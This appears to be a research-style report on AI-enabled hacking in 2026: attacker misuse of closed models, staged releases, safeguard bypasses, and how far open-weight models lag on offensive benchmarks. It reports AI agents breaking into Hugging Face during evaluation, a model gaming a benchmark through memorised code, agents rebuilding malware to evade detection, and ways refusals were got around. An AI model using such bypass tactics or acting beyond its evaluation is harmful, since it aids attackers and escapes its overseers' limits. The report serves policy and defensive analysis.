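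If a technique takes a skilled person 40 hours to master, teaching it to 1,000 people takes 40,000 hours of their time, and some of them will never be very good at it. A developer trains a model only once, and an attacker can then rent 100 copies that are all equally good at the technique. Criminals and intelligence agencies also have reasons to keep what they learn secret from each other, which slows the spread of human skill even more.

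People can share what they know faster by turning it into software. Once someone publishes a working exploit, a beginner can run it the same day. But an exploit usually works only under the conditions its author planned for, and a beginner won't know how to repair it when those conditions differ. A model that has learned the technique can often adapt it.

Human hackers keep one advantage over copies of the same model, because they don't all have the same weaknesses. Balassone and colleagues worry that if many groups use the same model, investigators will no longer be able to tell them apart by their methods. Those shared methods could also help defenders recognise that a model is attacking, and a trap that catches one copy would have a good chance of catching the others. The developer could remove the habit that the trap exploits in the next release, but this would affect only attackers who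 switch to it.

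## How soon do attackers use the newest closed models?

Attackers appear to start using ordinary public models within months of release, perhaps within weeks. They take longer to get the strongest models. By the end of August 2026, almost five months after giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic had found nobody using its Mythos-class models for hacking.

The developer causes part of the delay. Its own staff use a new model first, and selected defenders may get it next. The public may then get a version with filters that block most hacking requests, so an attacker has to get around the filters or find another way to reach the model.

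### Fifteen weeks from first use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, after six weeks of internal use, the company gave the model to members of Project Glasswing. On 9 June, after nine weeks of restricted access, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards.

If time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, a company that releases a model to the public after fifteen weeks would by then have an internal model with a time horizon about 1.7 times as long.

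Glasswing's members could use the restricted period to fix flaws, but a fix helps only the organisations that install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a 2024 survey of organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% installed fixes monthly or more often, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. Many would still have been exposed on 9 June even if Glasswing had produced a fix for their equipment in its first week. IAPS also notes that Glasswing seemed to leave out the main manufacturers of such equipment.

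Even after 9 June, people can't get Mythos-level help from Anthropic with most hacking unless they get past Fable's filters, because Fable usually passes such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable queries for 30 days to look for misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Outsiders may have gained access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access. The statement did not confirm that the access had occurred.

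Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and Anthropic says they all failed. But the group did steal access keys belonging to Anthropic's customers, which let it run publicly available models at the customers' expense.

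### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI has also released its strongest models in stages. It first limited the GPT-5.6 family to trusted partners in June 2026, after talks with the US government, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra had a much shorter restricted period than Mythos Preview. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking skill and would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era,"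 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Defenders therefore had a head start of days, compared with nine weeks for Mythos Preview, although OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of testers.

Approved defenders can get models with fewer safeguards through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, introduced on 10 August. OpenAI checks applicants' identities and monitors what they do. Since September, it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key.

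OpenAI compared these versions by measuring how often each one would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol had already been trained to refuse. Someone who got hold of an approved Daybreak Blue account would still have to get around those refusals. The requests were fairly blunt, though, and a patient attacker might split the work into steps that look harmless.

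GPT-5.6-Cyber is far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to help with hacking, but it isn't always better at it. It did better on ExploitGym and worse on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns. Restricting access to it therefore mostly keeps attackers from using a model that readily helps them. The restrictions do less to limit attackers' hacking ability, because anyone who can talk Sol, the public model, into helping gets close to the same ability.

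### Misuse that developers have found

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that, according to CSIS, was probably run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, the attackers had turned Claude Code into an agent that could carry out much of an attack with little human direction. It automated 80% to 90% of the operation.

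Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, that this approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

One of these operations matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), this is another name for APT29, the Russian group whose methods Irregular used in its test. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Their AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected.

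This weakens the argument that defenders could gain an advantage by adapting to a frozen model. The defenders adapted by learning to recognise the malware, but the agents responded within the same operation, even though the model's weights had not changed. However, the agents had an unusually clear signal, because a security product either flags a file or it doesn't. A defender who quietly watches an intruder gives no such signal.

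Another group, of Chinese-speaking operators including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. It saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could resume where the last had stopped. These notes in a scaffold were evidently good enough to keep a long campaign going, although the sceptics had expected them to be a poor substitute for learning on the job. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

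In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. That is a lot for one person, but the activist may have picked organisations with weak security. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group worked faster, in one case going from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

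Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

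Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, unusually thorough explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the criminals used its Gemini models, but it couldn't identify the model they used.

### How long is the gap between release and misuse?

Developers rarely name the exact model in their reports, so in most of these cases we can't tell how soon after a model's release attackers used it. Anthropic says only that the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no hacking with Fable or Mythos. The one case involving those models was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

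The Android malware PROMPTSPY is a rare exception. Its code sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which replies with where to tap. Google released that model in mid-2025 and described the malware in May 2026, so the gap was at most about 11 months. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and finding a button on a screen doesn't require expert hacking skill, so the malware's makers may have had no reason to use a newer model.

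| Model | Released | Known misuse | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, model version not named | Early 2025 | Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | At most 9 months from the tool's launch | CSIS |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Mid-2025 | PROMPTSPY malware, described by May 2026 | At most 11 months | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Claude, version not named | Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Activist's campaign, spring 2026 | 5 to 8 months if Sonnet 4.5, under 4 months if Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
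| Unknown | Unknown | Exploit for a login flaw, disclosed May 2026 | Unknown | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, restricted | No hacking found by the end of August 2026 | More than 4 months, if there was none | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | No hacking found by the end of August 2026 | More than 2 months, if there was none | Anthropic |

Even when the model is known, the date of a report is a poor guide to the date of the misuse. The gap that outsiders see has several parts:

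publication − release = (first misuse − release) + (detection − first misuse) + (publication − detection)

Suppose someone misuses a model one month after its release, the developer notices two months later, and its next threat report comes out four months after that. Judging by the report's date, the gap between release and misuse looks like seven months, although the attacker waited only one. Delays this long are realistic. Anthropic published its latest report on 10 September 2026, so the public could have waited nine months to hear about an attack from December.

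Detection can also fail altogether, so the absence of known hacking with Mythos or Fable is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it seems. An attacker with a stolen key looks like the customer who owns it. Attackers also divide their work among several companies' models. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said this gives investigators "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). In one case, people used ChatGPT to refine a phishing tool they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

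If Fable 5's filters sent an attacker's requests to the older Opus 4.8, Opus handled them, but it's unclear which model Anthropic would name in its count.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common misuse is, either. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of bans depends partly on how hard the company looked. Martin notes that the September report gives no overall figures. It covers only the most notable cases, which can show what a capable attacker does with Claude but not what a typical one does.

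### What novices could do with chatbots, and then with agents

Skilled groups would probably benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is wrong. The best evidence on unskilled attackers comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 157 people, some novices and others with a technical background.

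Only half of the participants could use AI chatbots. Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks, that covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used leading models from August 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, o3, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

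On the easiest chain, chatbots raised the share of participants who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a chatbot. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The chatbots may still have had an effect, because the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. If the participants were spread evenly, each combination of skill level and AI access had only about 39 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size is roughly 20 points.

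The novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic knowledge, or enough motivation, to get started. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, the average gain in speed would look smaller than it was.

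Safeguards slowed people down but didn't stop them. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. Someone with only an afternoon to spend might give up at that point, but a criminal who expects to make money from the attack probably wouldn't.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

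Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month after the trial ended, so the trial's results were out of date before RAND published them in May. Anyone who used them to judge what novices could do that spring would have been badly wrong.

The comparison changes both the model and the software around it, since Claude Code runs commands itself, while participants in the trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice. RAND's follow-up didn't test the older models in Claude Code, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from new weights. Given how much scores fall when agents can't run commands, the agent software probably accounts for a large share of the improvement.

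The follow-up didn't include novices, either. A real beginner would have to install Claude Code, notice when a process had frozen and choose a worthwhile target. RAND thinks installation is becoming less of an obstacle, partly because a chatbot can help with it. RAND also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, and it could happen in real life when a company only partly cleans up after an attack.

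None of the challenges had an active defender. The follow-up is good evidence that beginners can now direct attacks on unprotected systems with known weaknesses, but it provides little evidence of how they would do against a company that is watching for attacks.

### Have attacks risen in step with test scores?

Attacks have probably increased, but the available figures can't show that they have grown as fast as the models' hacking skill. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries who use AI in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS. A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would grow almost sixfold in a year.

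The two numbers measure different things, so the slower growth in attacks doesn't show that the models' skill is going unused. An attacker might use a model with a longer horizon on one valuable target instead of six easy ones. CrowdStrike's figure would also rise if existing criminals started using AI for the attacks they were already making.

The time attackers take to exploit a newly published flaw has fallen much more sharply. IAPS reports an average of 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026, using data on 3,529 pairs of flaws and exploits. The average halved about every 16 months between 2018 and 2025. If the 2025 figure represents the middle of that year, the average has since halved about every two months.

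AI may explain some of that drop, but recent averages can be far too low because the slow attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit half of all flaws after one day and the other half after two years. The true average is about a year, but in April the only recorded exploits of flaws published since January would be the fast ones, which average one day. Whether this affects the IAPS figures depends on how the flaws are grouped, but a fall from 23 days to 20 hours in so short a time is a good reason to suspect it.

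Some of the earlier decline must have had other causes, since GPT-4 didn't come out until 2023. Even so, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits the timing of the summer and early autumn releases but doesn't show which models the attackers used.

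Attacks and test scores can change independently. According to CSIS, 82% of the intrusions that defenders detected in 2025 used no malware, and many attackers log in with a stolen password. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on a phishing email written by AI. Models could write convincing emails long before they could build exploits, so a rise in phishing might have little to do with scores on ExploitGym.

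People can also be the bottleneck. In Anthropic's cases, humans still chose the targets and turned stolen data into money. If a gang can negotiate with only five victims a week, it won't earn ten times as much by using a model that breaks into 50 companies. The gang could hire more negotiators or automate the negotiations, but either would take longer than switching to a new model.

IAPS wants the US government to set up a bureau that collects data on cyber incidents and tracks how AI affects them. Until someone does this, most of the numbers will come from companies that sell security products or AI models.

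### The case that the danger is overstated

CSIS argued in spring 2026 that AI was making familiar crimes faster and cheaper, while autonomous AI attacks were still "largely aspirational". It considered fears of such attacks understandable but misplaced, and worried that defenders would prepare for exotic new exploits and neglect stolen passwords and old flaws.

Its main example is an attack on nine Mexican government agencies, in which one person using Claude Code and ChatGPT took over hundreds of servers and copied hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. CSIS treats the case as evidence that humans are still central, because the attacker directed every stage. IAPS uses it to show how much a lone attacker can now do.

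Both readings are right, but the second matters more to the victims. An attack can do enormous damage without being autonomous, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report. Claude Code's safeguards also didn't delay the Mexican attack for long. According to CSIS, the model ran live commands 40 minutes after refusing to help.

Recent incidents also weaken the claim that autonomous attacks are rare. In November, Google reported that attackers had used a framework of several AI agents to exploit flaws autonomously in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). In July, OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face while they were being evaluated. The unreleased model played a key role, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in shows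 that such models can succeed against a live company without a human attacker.

CSIS's claim about the methods is better supported. Anthropic agrees that the attacks it found were mostly familiar ones, involving stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and says that none depended on an entirely new technique. Some of its cases did involve previously unknown flaws, but these were new examples of known kinds. Basic security measures would therefore have stopped many of these attacks, whichever model the attackers used.

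James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks some of the alarm about Mythos comes from a deliberate public relations campaign. He argues that countries such as Russia, China and the United States have probably had similar abilities for years, at greater expense, and that their hackers already succeed so often that a better tool can't add much. In his view, fear of escalation holds governments back in peacetime, not a shortage of exploits. He expects a surge in cybercrime, but not an existential threat.

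Lewis's argument about the major powers is plausible but hard to check, because governments keep these abilities secret. It is also no reason to worry less about other attackers, since he expects the biggest gains to go to countries and criminals that have lacked the resources to hack well. He is especially worried about banks.

CSIS disagrees about who gains most, citing CrowdStrike's view that moderately skilled groups benefit more than others because beginners can't spot a model's mistakes. RAND's trial supports this view for the chatbots of 2025, since few novices completed a whole attack with their help. The follow-up supports Lewis, because an agent that runs its own commands can find and fix many of its own mistakes. Lewis's prediction looks more reliable as more attackers switch from chatbots to agents.

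Many criminals have gone to considerable trouble to keep using Claude. Anthropic describes a market in stolen keys and discounted access, including one gang that advertised cheap Claude access, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' logins. This demand suggests that attackers still see some advantage in the leading closed models, although stolen keys would also appeal to them simply because someone else pays. Some security practitioners still object to the attention closed models get, because they think the developers' safeguards do little more than hinder honest testers while criminals turn to Chinese models.

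## How soon do freely downloadable models catch up?

In 2026, the best open-weight models have usually hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Most of these open-weight models come from two Beijing companies, Z.ai (which makes GLM) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). The lag looks shorter when an open-weight model only has to succeed once on a hard test than when it has to succeed reliably.

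### What changes when the weights are public

The safeguards that slow attackers on closed models mostly depend on the developer running the model. Anthropic can pass a hacking request to a weaker model, keep a record of it and ban the customer. Z.ai can't do any of this when someone runs GLM on their own machines. A model's training to refuse requests comes with its weights, but AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

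Developers also can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Companies eventually retire their closed models, but a downloaded copy keeps working and people can share it. The hacking skill available to criminals therefore never falls below that of the best open-weight model released so far.

Privacy may matter to attackers as much as skill. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that hackers who used closed models had to hide from a company that was watching them, and risked exposure later. Saxe thinks this helped limit their use of AI agents until June 2026, when GLM-5.2 came out and a group could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

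The memory needed to store freely downloadable models suggests that a well-funded gang could run some of them itself. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes, and eight H200 chips hold about 1,130. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is better at hacking but has only 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so three of the same chips could store it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about 20. These figures leave out the memory a model needs while it works.

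Anyone with the weights can also keep training them. A group with enough hardware and expertise could train GLM on records of its own attacks. The attacker, instead of the developer, would then be doing the batch retraining.

Defenders benefit from open weights too, because they can study a private copy without sending sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

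### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far freely downloadable models lag behind closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking puzzles, then looked for an older closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two releases. Of the 70 puzzles, 18 were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for those with one to three years in security, 19 for those with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

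GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In *Import AI 465*, Clark places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If it was closer to GPT-5, it lagged by about eight and a half months.

AISI also gave each model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The headline lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro is behind on long attacks.

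AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the puzzle results because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because the next step was too hard or because it had lost track of a long attack. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, suspects that open-weight models can look strong on familiar tests but generalise less well. The longer lag on whole networks fits that idea, but slightly more mistakes at every step could also explain it.

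In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. Results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also suggest a substantial lag that year. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, solved 40.0% of Cybench, while Opus 4, released that May, solved 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

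Even then, whether open-weight models had caught up depended on the test. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5% on Cybench, beating Opus 4, but only 42.2% on CVE-Bench. On Cybench alone, open-weight models would appear to have caught up with Opus 4 within three months.

Two other 2026 estimates fall within AISI's range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several hacking tests and also finds the model similar to Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind, and 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* identifies the model Lyptus measured as GLM-5.

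### How large a gap in skill?

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in time horizon if the best horizon doubles at a steady rate:

closed model's horizon / open model's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag means the best closed model's horizon is 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model's, and a seven-month lag means it is 2.8 times as long. If the best closed model can do tasks that take an expert eight hours, the best open-weight model can do tasks that take roughly three to four and a half hours. Lyptus's lag of 5.7 months equals its doubling time since 2024, so GLM-5's horizon was about half that of the best closed models.

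The same lag means a larger gap in skill when progress speeds up. If horizons began to double every three months, a lag of four to seven months would leave the open-weight model's horizon 2.5 to 5 times shorter. Defenders would have the same number of months to prepare for a bigger jump.

### What the open-weight models cost

A 100-million-token attempt at "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt of the same length would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

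V4-Pro doesn't get as far, so the puzzles are a better comparison. On puzzles that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per puzzle and V4-Pro cost $0.28. On puzzles that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could save a lot by accepting the lag for work that an older model can already do.

But the lowest prices come with less privacy. Someone who pays DeepSeek's advertised price sends every request to DeepSeek, which can keep a record. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to buy or rent chips, and a lone user can't keep them busy enough to match the price of a service with thousands of customers. AISI used other hosting companies, so it warns that real costs may differ.

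### Kimi K3 and the meaning of "catching up"

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights, according to TechInformed. In a joint test before the weights came out, it completed the network "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Mythos Preview, the first closed model to complete that network, had come out in April, so the lag was a little over three months.

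A single success can be luck, since a model that completes the network only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Average progress is a better guide. K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a model five months older. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best US models averaged 28.5. The two most reliable US models had completed the network in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts, far more often than K3.

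The gap was even wider in building exploits. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack on Chrome's V8 engine, and K3 earned 32% of the available credit. But it did not gain full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. Given that result, K3's true success rate on similar tasks is unlikely to be above about 7%.

| What K3 had to match | Closed model that did it | Lag |
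|---|---|---|
| One completion of "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
| Average progress on "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 months |
| Completing "The Last Ones" in most attempts | Later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | K3 had not caught up |
| Full control on about half of ExploitBench | Best US models, by July 2026 | K3 had not caught up |

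Which of these matters depends on the attacker. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal with a hundred possible victims, but not for a spy with a single target.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similarly mixed results. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any attack on CyScenarioBench, where closed models first succeeded in early 2026. K3 solved no tasks on FrontierCyber, which requires finding unknown flaws in real products. Irregular thinks K3 has enough security knowledge but is less reliable over a long operation and less able to turn partial progress into a finished attack.

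The Decoder offers another explanation. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distillation, that is, training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain plenty of good programming but few exploits. Training on them could produce a model that has excellent general scores but is particularly weak at hacking.

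This is possible, but nobody has proved it. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3, so its answers could have influenced only the end of K3's training, though Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Small differences in reliability could also explain the result without distillation, because they compound over the many steps of an exploit.

Even if the distillation theory is right, the weakness may not last, because a developer can train its model directly on hacking tasks, as Z.ai did with its next release.

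### GLM-5.3, from August 2026

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company held back the weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model. GLM-5.3 is only about two months newer than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that the new model's ability to develop exploits was more than double the old one's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

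Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. The US government puts it at around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of hacking skill to estimate a lag of six to seven months.

The difference matters because a four-month lag would mean that a model of roughly Mythos Preview's skill is now available to everyone, while a lag of six or seven months would mean that none is. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both jumped well above the earlier trend in April, were among the best closed models four months before GLM-5.3's release, but neither existed six or seven months before it.

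Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos in hacking skill. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions are worthwhile, but reporting a large lead for Mythos could have served that interest just as well.

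Irregular's results suggest a longer lag on whole attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has reported for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra, which came out at about the same time as GLM-5.3's weights, completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with slightly different tests.

Some of GLM-5.3's other scores probably overstate its skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped it. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may not distort their comparison with GLM-5.3 much.

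Z.ai's own ExploitBench score can't fairly be compared with an average over single runs. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company ran each task three times and credited the model with every stage it reached in any of them. If the model reaches a stage in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, this method credits it with that stage 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026

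Moonshot took the opposite approach to Z.ai. It says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model came out in October and its weights in November.

The cuts reduced K3.1 Pro's skill only a little, if at all. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than "The Last Ones". Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights were published, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Much of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill may have carried over from programming, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview.

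One of the new networks, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine and stronger login methods. K3.1 Pro completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With only ten attempts each, one model could still have twice the success rate of the other. But the two were also comparable on the other networks, so K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be far behind.

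Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that a successful run cost about $42. An attacker also has to pay for failed runs. With three successes in ten runs, each success on Doing Life would cost about $140 if failed runs cost the same as successful ones. Faisal also reports that AISI tested a hosted copy of K3.1 Pro, so the result applies to downloaded copies only if Moonshot published the same weights.

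Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every run it was able to finish. Astra came out on 3 September, so by early December the lag on Zero Energy was already three months and still growing. Lag estimates generally leave out cases like this, because nobody can measure the full lag until an open-weight model catches up.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Test | Lag | Source |
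|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Early 2026 | Lyptus's 291 tasks | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Spring 2026 | AISI's puzzles | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI's puzzles | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | "The Last Ones" | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI's combined tests | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | US government tests | About 4 months | AsiaOne |
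| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Three new AISI networks | About 5 months | AISI |

### Why the lag may be shorter for attackers

AISI says its July study probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adapt its setup to get the most out of them. Criminals who use the same model for months have good reason to adapt their setup to it.

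Safeguards make a bigger difference. In most of these comparisons, the testers had switched off the closed models' filters. Ordinary customers can't do that, and Fable usually passes their hacking requests to the much weaker Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, refused none of AISI's tasks. So an attacker who can't get around Anthropic's filters can probably already get more help from the best downloadable model than from Anthropic's models.

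Whether an open-weight model refuses also depends heavily on how someone asks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. When CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.

### An attack on current versions of Firefox

The best evidence of what an open-weight model can do to real software comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Firefox is open-source, so its developers' fixes become public before users receive the update that contains them. For each version of Firefox, the researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that were public when that version came out and up to 48 hours to break into the browser.

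The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox's other defences still blocked attacks based on the fixes alone, so for the most recent versions the model also had to use a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

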